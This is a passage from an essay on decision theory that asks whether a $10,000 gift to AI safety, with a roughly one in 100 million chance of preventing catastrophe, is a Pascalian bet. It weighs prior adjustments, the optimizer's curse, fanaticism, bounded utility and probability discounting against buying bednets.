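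The shape of the prior matters a great deal when the evidence is good, because a heavy tail allows strong evidence of a very high value to count. Under a power-law prior of the same steepness, scaled to have a mean of 1, an estimate of 1,000 with an error of 10 stays at almost exactly 1,000, whereas the normal prior cut it to 10.9. But if the error is 1,000, the adjusted estimate is about 1 under either prior, because the evidence is too weak for the heavy tail to make a difference.

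AI giving falls between these extremes. At the central guess, a $10,000 gift does about 34 times as much good as bednets, counting only people alive today. Suppose, for illustration, that the typical gift to charity does a hundredth as much good as bednets, and that about 95% of gifts are within a factor of 100 of that. Applying Karnofsky's formula to the logarithms gives a prior with a moderately heavy tail. The gift's adjusted expected value is then about 2.2 times that of bednets if the central guess has a typical error of a factor of ten, and 0.4 times if the typical error is a factor of a hundred. The adjustment therefore removes most, and possibly all, of the apparent advantage.

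Applying the full adjustment could be too harsh, because estimators have usually included some scepticism already. The central guess assumes that large sums have only a modest effect, so the full adjustment counts some of the same doubts twice. On the other hand, Karnofsky gives more weight to a conclusion when several unrelated lines of analysis support it, and the estimates for gifts and careers are not independent, because both use the same guess about what the whole field achieves.

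Karnofsky thinks his adjustment defeats the case for a charity that relies on the size of the stakes and has no strong argument for its own effectiveness, but he said it doesn't defeat the case for existential risk charity in general. This is close to Chappell's view, and it means the donor still has to find out how strong a charity's argument is.

### The optimizer's curse

Even if every estimate is unbiased, the highest one is probably too high, because an estimate is more likely to come out highest if its errors happened to be favourable. People who choose the option with the highest estimate therefore tend to be disappointed, an effect called the optimizer's curse.

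This overestimation can be severe when there are many candidates. Manifund's $1 million funding round drew 581 applications and funded 33. Suppose all 581 projects were equally good, and reviewers' estimates had a random error with a standard deviation of half a project's true value. The 33 projects with the highest estimates would then look about twice as good as they really were, and funding them would do no more good than funding 33 at random.

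The optimizer's curse can also affect donors who don't use spreadsheets. Coverage Critic's *The optimizer's curse wrong way reductions* (2019) notes that informal comparisons between charities also involve uncertainty, possible bias and something like optimisation. A donor to AI safety has usually optimised several times, choosing the cause whose expected value looked highest, then an organisation within it, and perhaps a project. The curse is worse where errors are larger, so it biases these choices towards speculative causes over well-studied ones like bednets.

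With the right prior, Karnofsky's adjustment also corrects for the optimizer's curse, because it lowers the noisiest high estimates the most. But nobody knows the right prior for AI safety projects. An easier precaution is to compare the highest estimate with the next highest ones. If a project looks a hundred times better than others doing similar work, the most likely explanation is a mistake in the estimate.

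### When the evidence can't tell a probability from zero

A more drastic response is to treat some probabilities as zero. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* argues that this can be reasonable when the evidence is too imprecise, but not just because a probability is small. A weather forecaster may be able to distinguish a 10% chance of rain from a 30% chance, but not 11% from 12%. Similarly, if your evidence can't distinguish one in a billion from zero, it may be reasonable to use zero.

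On this account the threshold is less arbitrary than Buffon's or Monton's, because it depends on how good the evidence is. A lottery ticket with a one in 300 million chance of winning is above the threshold, since anyone can count the possible draws, while the mugger's promise is below it.

The estimate that a $10,000 gift lowers the risk of extinction by one in 100 million is the gift's share of the estimated effect of $10 billion, so the evidence has to distinguish one percentage point from zero for the whole sum. That is much easier than distinguishing one in 100 million from zero for a single gift. No conceivable study could do the latter, which is why AI giving may at first look more like the mugger's promise. Dividing the total effect among gifts adds no further uncertainty as long as small gifts do roughly their share.

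Giving the mugger a million wallets wouldn't make his promise possible to assess by ordinary means. With AI safety, people can at least see the mechanism working on a small scale. When OpenAI asked Redwood Research for help after the Hugging Face attack, it was using expertise that donors had paid for. But people can't see how much this lowers the chance of a catastrophe, and the published estimates of a gift's effect differ by a factor of 2,000. So AI safety giving has some evidence behind it, but fails Chappell's stricter test of being robustly grounded. To avoid being a Pascalian bet, it has to meet the other half of his criterion, that the probability isn't ridiculously tiny.

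Rethink Priorities also discusses a case in which rounding down seems wrong. An asteroid is approaching, and you can buy a missile whose chance of stopping it is somewhere between zero and one in 900 million. Treating that chance as zero looks reckless, because wrongly doing nothing could be far worse than wasting a missile. But suppose terrorists might steal the missile and use it to push an asteroid towards Earth. Buying it then has a tiny chance of preventing a disaster and a tiny chance of causing one, so caution no longer favours buying it. AI giving resembles this second case if safety work can do harm, and otherwise the first.

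### Work that makes things worse

Work meant to reduce AI risk can clearly increase it. Safety research may also make AI systems more capable, or reassure a company enough that it releases a system it would have held back. A campaign may provoke a backlash. Some people in the field think a safety researcher should work at one of the more responsible AI companies, while others think she should leave and campaign for a pause, and each group may regard the other's advice as dangerous.

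These harms count against the difference-making probability. In the middle illustration, $10 billion of spending removes a tenth of a 10% baseline risk, or one percentage point. The central guess assumes this figure is already net of any harm. If it isn't, the harm must be subtracted, and it arises in the 90% of cases where there would otherwise have been no catastrophe.

| Chance that $10 billion causes a catastrophe where there would have been none | Net change in risk | Effect of $10,000 on expected lives |
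|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 point lower | 82 saved |
| 0.5% | 0.55 points lower | 45 saved |
| 1.1% | About zero | About zero |
| 1.5% | 0.35 points higher | 29 lost |

In the last row, the donor has paid $10,000 for a net one in 286 million chance of helping to cause human extinction. Her estimates there differ from those in the second row by a single percentage point, and nobody has measurements that precise.

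A whole field includes good and bad projects, so a donor can improve her odds of doing good by choosing among them. She might avoid research that companies could use directly to build more capable systems, or ask someone who opposes a project what harm it could do. This helps only if she is better than chance at telling which projects are harmful. Two well-informed donors who fund opposite sides of a dispute can't both be right, and their donations may largely cancel out.

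The possibility that a donation could backfire is a serious objection, but not a Pascalian one. If the donor's chance of affecting the outcome rose to one in ten, the Pascalian objection would be resolved, but backfire would be more worrying because the donor could do far more damage.

### Ranges of probability and unknown consequences

A donor who thinks the chance of $10 billion causing a catastrophe could be anything from zero to 1.5% might use the whole range instead of picking a number. Philosophers call this having imprecise probabilities. Under a common rule, she should call one option better than another only if it has the higher expected value under every probability assignment she considers reasonable. If the expected number of lives saved is between −29 and 82 for the gift and 2.4 for bednets, she can't call either option better under this rule.

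DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that people who want to do the most good for everyone, everywhere and at all times are always in this position because of *unawareness*. Many possible consequences of our actions have never occurred to us, and we understand the others only in outline. We also can't assume that the ones we have thought of are a fair sample, since people who like a project tend to think of reasons in its favour.

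His main example is AI control, which is research on preventing AI systems from doing damage even if they have bad aims. He guesses that such work could do anything from lowering the chance of a permanent AI takeover by two percentage points to raising it by one. He says he made these numbers up, and his point is that nothing justifies a narrower range. Even if the work prevents a takeover, he thinks it is unclear whether the result is better for the universe as a whole. That depends on how the humans who would settle space compare with the AI systems that would have done so, and perhaps on what alien civilisations would do with the same space.

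Greaves and MacAskill had denied that imprecision could matter this much. They thought no reasonable range would include a probability assignment on which reducing AI risk saves as little as 0.001 lives per $100, or a tenth of a life per $10,000. DiGiovanni replies that they underestimate how easily such work can backfire. He seems right about that, since modest changes to the table above were enough to produce a negative number.

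His argument is much weaker against a donor who gives to help people alive today. She doesn't need to compare human and machine civilisations over billions of years, because extinction would be bad for the people she cares about whatever happened afterwards. She still has to worry that the work will fail or backfire, but that risk depends on companies, governments and technology over a few decades, and evidence can help her estimate it.

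The argument also doesn't favour bednets. Saving a child's life has unknown effects on the distant future too, so an impartial donor can't say that bednets are better than AI safety, or better than doing nothing. DiGiovanni (2026) accepts this conclusion in *Cluelessness*, but thinks that other values, such as honesty and compassion, can still guide people. He also thinks that people who set aside the consequences they are clueless about should arguably favour causes with near-term benefits. That would be a reason to buy bednets, but it comes from a further principle about which consequences to ignore.

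DiGiovanni asked for critiques, and in August 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum held a competition for them. It drew 76 essays (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*). First prize went to Thornley's *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*, which tries to show that some choices are better than others even with imprecise probabilities. Suppose that two probability assignments are both reasonable. Project A is worth 10 on the first and nothing on the second, project B is worth nothing on the first and 10 on the second, and project C is worth 4 on both. Neither A nor B beats C on both assignments, but tossing a coin to choose between A and B is worth 5 on both, which is a reason to prefer the coin toss to C.

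Thornley concludes that the donor should choose an option, such as A or B, that is uniquely best on at least one reasonable assignment. One judge thought the argument was neat but replied that being best on one assignment is weak support for an option that may look terrible on another. The rule is also hard to apply. Thornley suggested ruling options out by comparing them with close variants, but a counterexample in the comments showed that this test doesn't work.

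Magnus Vinding argued that preferences should come in degrees. Aldred and Tremlett describe one of his measures, which divides the difference between the midpoints of two ranges by the sum of their half-widths. The score reaches 1 when the ranges stop overlapping. If bednets save between 1.4 and 3.4 lives and the AI gift saves between −29 and 82, the score is about 0.43, which is moderate support for the AI gift. This measure seems closer to how people think than a rule that gives no answer whenever two ranges overlap.

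A judge objected that the edges of the ranges are themselves hopelessly vague. If the worst reasonable estimate for the AI gift is 200 lives lost instead of 29, the score becomes −0.43, and the same measure favours bednets by the same amount. The three judges, including DiGiovanni, said that the essays had not significantly changed their minds. A prize of up to $50,000 is still open for a reply that does.

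## Arguments for and against fanaticism

A critic who holds premise (3) can accept the donor's estimate. Even if everyone knew that her $10,000 had exactly a 1 in 100 million chance of preventing a catastrophe, the critic would tell her not to make the gift, because it would almost certainly achieve nothing and the only reason to make it is the size of the stakes.

The view most directly opposed to this is fanaticism, which has an exact definition:

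For every probability *p* above zero and every finite good *u*, there is some finite good *U* such that a chance *p* of getting *U*, and otherwise nothing, is better than getting *u* for certain.

If fanaticism is true, premise (3) is hard to defend, because a large enough prize can make even a very improbable bet the better option. But rejecting fanaticism doesn't establish premise (3). To reject fanaticism, a person needs only one sure good and one probability such that she would keep the sure good over that chance of any prize, however large. She could still accept good bets with probabilities as low as one in a quadrillion, including the donation to AI safety, and refuse any below that. The critic therefore needs a reason to set the cutoff higher.

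Fanaticism is also a feature of a whole theory, so accepting one bet at 1 in 100 million doesn't make someone a fanatic, and a fanatic can reject such a bet. For example, someone who maximises expected value and sees no limit to how good things can get is a fanatic, but she would still buy bednets if she counted only people alive today and thought a donation to AI risk reduction had a 1 in 10 billion chance of success.

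### Two thousand trades

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a person on her deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth a hundred years that works with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap looks worth making. After 50,000 swaps, she holds a ticket for 10⁵⁰˒⁰⁰⁰ years with less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and she dies that night when it fails.

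The same thing happens with lives saved if the first option saves one life for certain and each trade cuts the chance of success by 1% while multiplying the number of lives by ten.

| Trades made | Chance of success | Lives saved if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Certain | 1 |
| 1 | 99% | 10 |
| 2 | 98.01% | 100 |
| 69 | About 50% | 10⁶⁹ |
| About 1,830 | 1 in 100 million | About 10¹⁸³⁰ |
| About 2,290 | 1 in 10 billion | About 10²²⁹⁰ |

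There are three ways to respond, and each is hard to accept:

- *Recklessness* is accepting every trade, and so letting one person die for a 1 in 10 billion chance of saving a vast number. It is nearly the same view as fanaticism.
- *Timidity* is refusing some trade, however much the prize grows. Somewhere on the list, a 1% cut in the chance of success outweighs any number of extra lives.
- *Giving up transitivity* is agreeing that each bet is better than the one before, but denying that the last is better than the first.

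Giving up transitivity means that preferences can run in a circle. Someone who thinks each trade is an improvement, but also prefers the sure life to the final bet, could pay a little for every trade and then pay again to return to the sure life, losing money and gaining nothing. Beckstead and Thomas don't favor this response, but they think it fair to take it more seriously after seeing the drawbacks of the other two.

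Most people find recklessness absurd. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) gives this intuition little weight because people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. These experiments are a good reason to distrust the feeling that a 1 in 100 million chance is the same as no chance, but a weaker reason to dismiss someone who understands the numbers, has gone through the trades, and still thinks the last bet is terrible.

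Beckstead and Thomas try to show that timidity requires more than refusing a single trade. Suppose a machine will save 1,000 lives if somebody draws a golden ticket, and the chance of drawing it is one in ten. An engineer redesigns the machine to save 10,000 lives, except that one time in a hundred it malfunctions and saves only 999. This is plainly an improvement. The next version saves 100,000 lives normally and 998 when it malfunctions. After a thousand redesigns, the machine saves 10¹⁰⁰³ lives when it works and nobody when it malfunctions. Each redesign made the normal result ten times better and the rare bad result one life worse, but together they lowered the chance of saving anyone from 10% to 9.9%. A person who thinks no number of lives could make up for that reduction has to object to one of the redesigns, and it's hard to see which.

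The devil's trades give an AI donor less support than she might expect. About 1,830 of them bring the chance down to 1 in 100 million, but by then the prize has 1,830 zeros. The AI donor's prize is 8.2 billion lives, about 3.4 billion times the 2.4 lives that bednets would save. Spread evenly over 1,830 trades, that is only 1.2% more lives for each 1% cut in the chance. Each trade would be slightly better than breaking even, but someone could sensibly refuse it.

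### Ancient Egypt and the Indus Valley

Wilkinson concedes that some people will happily refuse one of the trades, so he gives further arguments for fanaticism, including one about scale. Suppose someone thinks that a 1 in 10 billion chance of saving enough people is better than saving one person for certain, but that no prize at those odds is better than saving 1,000 for certain. If the number of lives on each side of the first comparison is multiplied by 1,000, her ranking reverses, though the structure of the choice hasn't changed. She could avoid this by saying that no prize at those odds is better than any certain good, however trivial. But then, somewhere between 1 in 10 billion and certainty, there must be two almost identical probabilities such that any benefit at the higher one, however small, is at least as good as any benefit at the lower one, however large.

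His main argument adapts an old objection against the view that we should try to raise the average quality of all lives, past ones included. On that view, whether to have a child depends partly on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, because their lives count toward the average. This seems absurd, since nobody should have to study ancient Egypt to make a decision that can't affect it.

People who deny fanaticism can also easily end up with a view on which the happiness of ancient Egyptians can affect whether a risky rescue is better than a safe one. If there is a limit to how good the world can be, a happier ancient Egypt brings the world closer to that limit and leaves less room for improvement today.

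Someone might avoid this by insisting that known facts about the distant past never change how she ranks her options. Wilkinson replies that *uncertainty* about the past can still change her ranking. He considers a person who prefers saving one life for certain to some long shot, and adds the same uncertainty about past events to both options. Using a result of Tarsney's, he shows that for some kinds of uncertainty, the long shot is then more likely to reach any given level of total value. This means the long shot *stochastically dominates* the other option, and almost every decision theorist agrees that an option that does so is better. So she has to prefer the long shot because of her uncertainty about events she can't affect.

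She could also try to remove the uncertainty, which Wilkinson imagines is about how well life went in the Indus Valley civilisation. If she spent years finding out exactly, she would go back to preferring the sure life, whatever she found. She knows this in advance, yet until she does the research she must prefer the long shot. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism.

The argument works only if we assign a substantial chance to the past having been either extremely good or extremely bad. Nobody is that uncertain about the Bronze Age, though people might be about the whole universe. A bigger problem for the argument is that fanatics face the same difficulties.

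### The St Petersburg gamble

Flip a fair coin until it lands heads. If that takes one flip, the gamble saves 2 lives. If it takes two, it saves 4, then 8, and so on, doubling each time. The expected number of lives saved is

(½ × 2) + (¼ × 4) + (⅛ × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which is infinite. But every result the gamble can have is finite. Someone who ranks options by expected lives therefore thinks the gamble is better than anything it could produce. If it saves 1,024 people, she would rather have a fresh gamble than the people.

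Beckstead and Thomas show that every reckless theory ranks some gamble above each of its own possible results, a problem usually associated with expected value. Under a reckless theory, for any prize there is a second prize so large that a 1/2 chance of it is better than the first, a third so large that a 1/4 chance of it is better than the second, and so on. A gamble that offers a 1/2 chance of the second prize, a 1/4 chance of the third, and so on is therefore better than any prize it could yield.

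Fanatics must therefore reject at least one of two rules that look like common sense. The first is that an option is better than its rival whenever it is better than every possible result of that rival. The second, which is even more basic, is that an option is at least as good as its rival whenever it turns out at least as well in every possible state.

Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, uses St Petersburg gambles against Wilkinson. If a fanatic can choose between two independent gambles of this kind, one standard and one that pays an extra life in every outcome, she should choose the richer one. But its payout will be finite, and once she learns what it is, she will prefer the other gamble, still unplayed. So she knows when she chooses that she will change her mind, whatever the payout.

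Fanatics can't ignore distant events either. Wilkinson gives a short proof of this in a later paper, *Egyptology and Fanaticism*. Suppose one ticket gives you the St Petersburg gamble if a coin lands heads, and another gives you the gamble if the same coin lands tails. The tickets are equally good. Now suppose that people on a distant planet hold a heads ticket for the same coin, and that the gamble would save the same number of lives on either planet. The total number of lives saved then depends on which ticket you choose on Earth.

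| Your ticket | Probability ½ | Probability ¼ | Probability ⅛ | And so on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0 | 4 | 8 | … |
| Tails | 2 | 4 | 8 | … |

The tails ticket is now better only because of what the people on the other planet are holding. Wilkinson accepts that this defeats the simplest form of his argument, but maintains that a more careful form is still compelling.

Russell endorses neither fanaticism nor its rejection. The most general versions of the rules about ignoring distant events and not planning to change your mind conflict with fanaticism, but weaker versions, combined with some further assumptions, support it. He concludes that every consistent view is very strange and that confidence in any of them is premature. I expect most readers who work through the examples to agree.

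### How large the prize has to be

Most of the trouble for fanatics comes from gambles with infinitely many possible results. The rule about ignoring distant uncertainty is consistent if it covers only finite cases, and it then supports taking long shots on definite terms. Kosonen's *Tiny probabilities of great value* works through an argument of this kind that goes back to Russell. For example, suppose you prefer saving one life for certain to a 28% chance of saving four, and a lottery on a distant planet also saves some lives there.

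| | 28% | 24% | 24% | 24% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure option | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Risky option | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Distant planet | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Sure option plus planet | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Risky option plus planet | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Both totals range from one to four lives, but the risky total has a 28% chance of being four and a 24% chance of being one, while the sure total has those chances reversed. The risky total is therefore better. If the distant planet shouldn't affect your choice, the risky option is also better without it.

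With a 1 in 100 million chance instead of 28%, the same construction works once the prize is just over 100 million lives for each life given up. That is almost exactly the ratio at which the gamble breaks even in expected value. Eight billion lives against 2.4 is a ratio of about 3.3 billion to one, well above that threshold.

Russell asks why anyone should trust the finite rule when the general rule behind it is false, and he leaves the question open. One answer is that many sound rules of arithmetic also fail for infinite sums, but people still use them for finite ones. This answer is harder to accept for someone who thinks the universe may really be infinite.

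Kowalczyk's *Saving Fanaticism* reaches the same conclusion without distant planets. A volcano threatens two islands, one with a single inhabitant and the other with four. A rescue boat is certain to reach the small island if it heads there, but has only a one-in-three chance of reaching the large one. If nobody knows who is on which island, each of the five people has a 1/5 chance of being saved if the boat heads for the small island, and a 4/5 × 1/3 = 4/15 chance if it heads for the large one. Heading for the large island is therefore better for everybody. Since it doesn't matter which people the boat saves, heading there should still be better when everybody knows who is where.

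The argument works for any numbers, as long as the risky rescue saves more people on average. In the donor's case, if nobody knew who was at risk from malaria, her bednets would give each of the world's 8.2 billion people about one chance in 3.4 billion of being saved. Her gift to AI safety would give each of them one chance in 100 million, so everyone would want her to choose AI safety.

A critic can reply that people do know who is at risk. A child in Congo may gain a great deal from a net, while each of the others gains almost nothing from the gift, and perhaps many tiny gains don't add up to a claim as strong as hers. Kowalczyk also limits his conclusion to which outcome is better to aim at, and allows that what people ought to do may be a separate question. Still, the critic has to explain why an option that everyone would choose without knowing their place becomes the worse one when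 they learn it.

Kowalczyk thinks people can be right to feel uneasy about particular long shots even if fanaticism is true. Suppose a reliable expert says that a donation has one chance in 80 quadrillion of saving 100 quadrillion lives, which is 1.25 lives on average. If the probability could be off by as little as one in 100 quadrillion, the true average could be anywhere from 0.25 to 2.25, so nobody can be sure that the donation is better than saving one life. The AI donor has a similar problem, with estimates ranging from 0.8 to 1,640 lives.

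### A ceiling on utility

The standard way to avoid fanaticism is to keep the mathematics of expected value but apply it to *utility*, a measure of how much an outcome counts in decisions, and to put an upper limit on utility. Suppose that saving *n* lives has a utility of

*n* / (*n* + *k*), where *k* is one billion.

Under one bounded utility function, each life saved adds about the same utility when the numbers are small, but total utility is one half at a billion lives and approaches but never reaches 1. A 1 in 100 million chance of any prize, however large, is therefore worth less than 10⁻⁸, which is about the utility of saving ten people for certain. Saving eleven people for certain is better than any prize at those odds, so a person with this utility function is not a fanatic.

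At the central guess, she still gives to AI safety, because the gift has an expected utility of about 8.9 × 10⁻⁹, compared with 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ for the bednets. If *k* were below about 250 million, she would buy bednets. So a ceiling can rule out the gift only if utility starts to level off at far fewer lives than the world's population.

The drawback of a ceiling becomes clear when many lives are at stake. With *k* at one billion, saving a trillion people for certain is better than a 99.9% chance of saving any number, however large. The trillionth person counts about a millionth as much as the first, though she has just as much to lose. Beckstead and Thomas can see why someone might place a limited value on extra years of her own life, but they find such a limit much less plausible for the lives of different people.

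A ceiling on how good outcomes can be also isn't enough by itself to justify refusing Yudkowsky's mugger, who threatens to kill people instead of promising to save them. That requires a floor, a limit on how bad outcomes can be. Near the floor, further deaths hardly count, which seems even worse than further rescues hardly counting near the ceiling.

The example above applied utility to the lives saved by one gift, but expected utility theorists more often apply it to how the whole world turns out. A ceiling on utility then *strengthens* the case for the AI gift. Suppose utility depends on how many of today's 8.2 billion people live out their lives, and each additional survivor adds a little less than the one before. The last 2.4 survivors then add less utility than the average 2.4. Losing everybody is therefore more than 3.4 billion times as bad as losing 2.4 people from a world that otherwise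 survives, so the AI gift's advantage over bednets is larger than the factor of 34 calculated from expected lives.

A ceiling of this second kind can even favor long shots, even if someone adopts it to avoid them. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians are almost sure that the past was wonderful too, but can't rule out a conspiracy to hide its horrors. If the past was wonderful, the world is already near the ceiling, so further improvements add almost no value. An action that helps a few people only if there was a conspiracy may therefore be better than one that helps everyone only if there wasn't.

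### What a donor can take from this

A donor who accepts fanaticism has no objection in principle to a 1 in 100 million chance. The problem is that she has no objection to much stranger bets either. Wilkinson compares spending $2,000 on bednets that will save one life with spending it on research into computers made of positronium, an exotic form of matter that might support infinitely many happy lives in the far future. He thinks the research is better, however small its chance of success. In the forum discussion *If you accept Fanaticism, how do you respond to Pascal's wager*, he also accepts a moral version of Pascal's wager. He suspects there is a way to refuse Pascal's mugger, who exploits his victim's way of making decisions, but says he has no concrete proposal.

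Beckstead and Thomas show that anyone who is fanatical about finite goods will find it hard to avoid being fanatical about infinite ones. If a tiny chance of a large enough finite good is better than any sure good, then the same chance of an infinite good must be better too. They suggest that this may make little practical difference, because a civilisation that survives and flourishes is also the one most likely to find infinite value, if any exists. There would still be reason to work against extinction, but the main reason would be that humanity's descendants might discover how to create infinite value, and the deaths of eight billion people would be a minor consideration.

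Being unsure about fanaticism may not be enough to avoid it. Suppose a donor is 99% confident that utility has a ceiling and 1% confident that it doesn't, and she takes a weighted average of the two views. The average has no ceiling, because 1% of something unlimited is unlimited, so she has to act like a fanatic when the stakes are high enough. She can avoid this by following only the theory she finds most likely, but then she gives no weight to a serious possibility that she is wrong. Beckstead and Thomas think the fanatical result could equally be a reason to reject the averaging.

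If she gives up transitivity, she can't use the devil's trades to argue for or against the gift, and has to compare the gift with bednets directly.

A donor who gives for the sake of people alive today can leave much of this debate unsettled. The number of lives she could save is capped, so she doesn't face a St Petersburg gamble. She needs only the claim that a one in 100 million chance of saving all of them is better than saving two or three for certain, and people can accept that whether or not they are fanatics. To reject it, a critic needs either a low limit on how much good one gift can do or a rule for ignoring small chances, because the absurdity of fanaticism is not enough to refute it.

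## Ignoring small probabilities and small differences in probability

The best-known rule for ignoring small chances is to treat very small probabilities as zero. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli described an early version of the St Petersburg gamble in a letter of 1713 and suggested this rule as a solution soon afterwards. Suppose the gamble pays dollars instead of lives, and a player ignores every result less likely than one in a million. She then ignores any run of more than 19 flips, and the gamble is worth about $19 to her instead of an infinite amount. The rule also lets Pascal refuse to hand over his wallet, however much the mugger promises.

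Philosophers call this probability discounting, or Nicolausian discounting. Monton defends it in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* by arguing that people who maximise expected utility in cases like these will very probably end up "poor and on death's door" for no good reason. He thinks there is no single correct threshold and each person may choose her own within reason, though one half would be irrational.

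The rule is incomplete unless it specifies which probabilities to ignore. For example, a critic might ignore any probability below one in a million, while a donor's $10,000 gift has a one in 100 million chance of preventing a catastrophe with a 10% baseline risk. Two of the main versions of the critic's rule don't exclude this gift, although he expects the rule to do so.

### Ignoring unlikely or extreme outcomes

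The simplest version, which Kosonen calls naive discounting, ignores unlikely *outcomes*. You drop every outcome whose probability is below the threshold, scale up the remaining probabilities so that they add to one, and maximise expected utility as usual. In the donor's case the outcomes are a catastrophe, at 10%, and no catastrophe, at 90%. Both probabilities are far above one in a million, so both outcomes stay in the calculation. Her gift lowers the 10% to 9.999999% and keeps its full value of 82 expected lives.

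The critic could get a different answer by describing the outcomes in more detail. Kosonen gives the example of extinction between one and two in the afternoon on 4 January 2055. If a 10% risk of extinction is spread evenly over a century, the chance of extinction in any given hour is about one in 9 million. A critic who counts each hour as a separate outcome will therefore ignore the entire risk. If he counted minutes instead, he could ignore a catastrophe that was almost certain. Kosonen considers this absurd, but it is hard to say what the right level of detail would be. Treating equally good outcomes as the same doesn't settle it, because each extra day of human life presumably adds some value, so extinction on Tuesday and extinction on Wednesday would still be different outcomes.

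Naive discounting also violates statewise dominance, the rule that an option must be preferred if it is at least as good in every possible state and better in one. A tiny chance of saving a life is better than no chance, but someone who rounds that chance down to zero will judge the two equally good. Using the ignored outcomes to break ties fixes this example, but Kosonen shows that the problem returns in more complicated ones.

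*Tail discounting* avoids both difficulties. You rank the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignore a small probability at each end, except to break ties. Describing the outcomes more finely doesn't change their order, so it doesn't change what you ignore.

Tail discounting doesn't help the critic either. If extinction is the worst possible outcome, ignoring the worst outcomes up to a total probability of one in a million still leaves an extinction risk of just under 10%, and the donation still lowers that risk by one in 100 million. To dismiss the donation, the critic would need a threshold higher than the baseline risk. Tarsney points out that for someone deciding whether to reduce a 50% risk of extinction very slightly, tail discounting is exactly as fanatical as maximising expected value.

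Kosonen argues that even a tiny baseline risk of extinction would probably still count under tail discounting, because extinction isn't extreme enough to fall in a tail. Some possible futures contain so much suffering that they are worse than extinction, and many others are better. As long as neither group is very improbable, extinction falls between the tails. Tail discounting may, however, exclude the best futures, such as those with settled galaxies and vast numbers of digital minds. That matters to a donor who relies on Bostrom's figure of 10⁵² lives, but not to one who gives for the sake of people alive today.

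A person can reject fanaticism and still give to AI risk reduction. In *In Defence of Moderation*, Barrett (2024) thinks common sense requires a more moderate view than fanaticism, and tail discounting is one. Someone who discounts tails with a threshold of one in a million will save one person for certain rather than accept a one in 10 billion chance of saving any number, but will still count the AI gift at full value. Tail discounting also has a serious fault. Kosonen describes in *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* how a trader can offer people who follow it a series of deals that leaves them paying for something they could have kept for free.

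### The No Difference Argument

What is improbable in the donor's case is that her gift matters. To ignore that, the critic has to ignore unlikely *states*, meaning ways the world might be that settle what each option leads to. Kosonen sets out the donor's situation using Greaves and MacAskill's lower bounds, with three states:

| | Catastrophe whatever she does | Catastrophe unless she gives | No catastrophe whatever she does |
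|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | About 0.1% | 1 in 10 billion | About 99.9% |
| Give to AI safety | Catastrophe | No catastrophe | No catastrophe |
| Do nothing | Catastrophe | Catastrophe | No catastrophe |

If the critic drops the middle column, the two rows become identical, so giving to AI safety is no better than doing nothing. Bednets save two lives in every state (Kosonen rounds down from 2.5), so the donor should buy bednets. Kosonen calls this the No Difference Argument and thinks it is the strongest of the three arguments from small probabilities she examines. The argument applies equally at the central guess, since one in 100 million is also below the critic's threshold.

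This is much closer to what critics of donations to AI risk reduction have in mind. The numbers in the middle column are tiny however high the baseline risk is. But Kosonen finds two faults in the rule behind this objection.

One problem is that nothing singles out those three columns as the right way to divide up the possibilities. AI could cause a catastrophe, or fail to, in many different ways. If the critic divides the states finely enough, every state falls below his threshold, including those in which bednets save children. Sorting the states by whether the donor makes a difference gives the answer he wants, but he needs an independent reason to sort them that way. The only principled method Kosonen can find is to group states by how good their outcomes are, and that doesn't reliably pick out cases where the donor is unlikely to matter. For example, a donor might have a 10% chance of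 preventing a catastrophe, spread evenly over 200,000 scenarios whose outcomes all differ slightly in value. Each scenario would have a probability of one in 2 million, so the critic would ignore them all and conclude that her gift is useless.

The other fault is that grouping states by value leads back to violations of statewise dominance. Kosonen's example is a choice between two space programmes whose success depends on which of four events happens. The table shows how many billions of years humanity lasts.

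| Event | Probability | Programme 1 | Programme 2 | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3% | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1% | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 1% | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| D | 95% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both programmes cost the same, and programme 1 is plainly better. It does as well as programme 2 in events A, C and D, and gives humanity three billion extra years in event B. Now suppose somebody compares each programme with doing nothing, and ignores any state with a probability of 2% or less. (The threshold is absurdly high, but it keeps the numbers simple.)

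- Programme 1 has a 2% chance of five billion years, which she ignores. She is left with a 3% chance of two billion and a 95% chance of one billion, so the programme is worth (0.03 × 2 + 0.95 × 1) / 0.98, or about 1.03.
- Programme 2 has a 1% chance of five billion years, which she also ignores. She is left with a 4% chance of two billion and a 95% chance of one billion, so the programme is worth (0.04 × 2 + 0.95 × 1) / 0.99, or about 1.04.

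She therefore chooses programme 2. Her mistake is to ignore programme 1's excellent result in event B while counting programme 2's mediocre one.

### A millionaire's circle

Perhaps the critic should compare the options with each other instead of with doing nothing. Kosonen shows that the critic's preferences can then be cyclic. Her example has a threshold of 2% and gifts that lower the risk of an AI catastrophe by one or two percentage points, but cycles also arise with more realistic figures. Suppose a donor has $1 million, the central guess is right, and all of her money would prevent any catastrophe that half of it would prevent.

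| Use of $1 million | Lives saved by bednets | Chance of preventing a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All to AI safety | 0 | 1 in 1 million |
| Half to each | 120 | 1 in 2 million |
| All to bednets | 240 | 0 |

If she ignores probabilities below one in a million, she ranks the options as follows:

- AI safety beats bednets. One in a million is just high enough to count, and it is worth 8,200 lives in expectation.
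- Bednets beat the even split. The split's one in 2 million chance is too small to count, which leaves 240 lives against 120.
- The even split beats AI safety. Their chances of preventing a catastrophe differ by only one in 2 million, which she ignores, and that leaves 120 lives against none.

Whatever she picks, she prefers something else.

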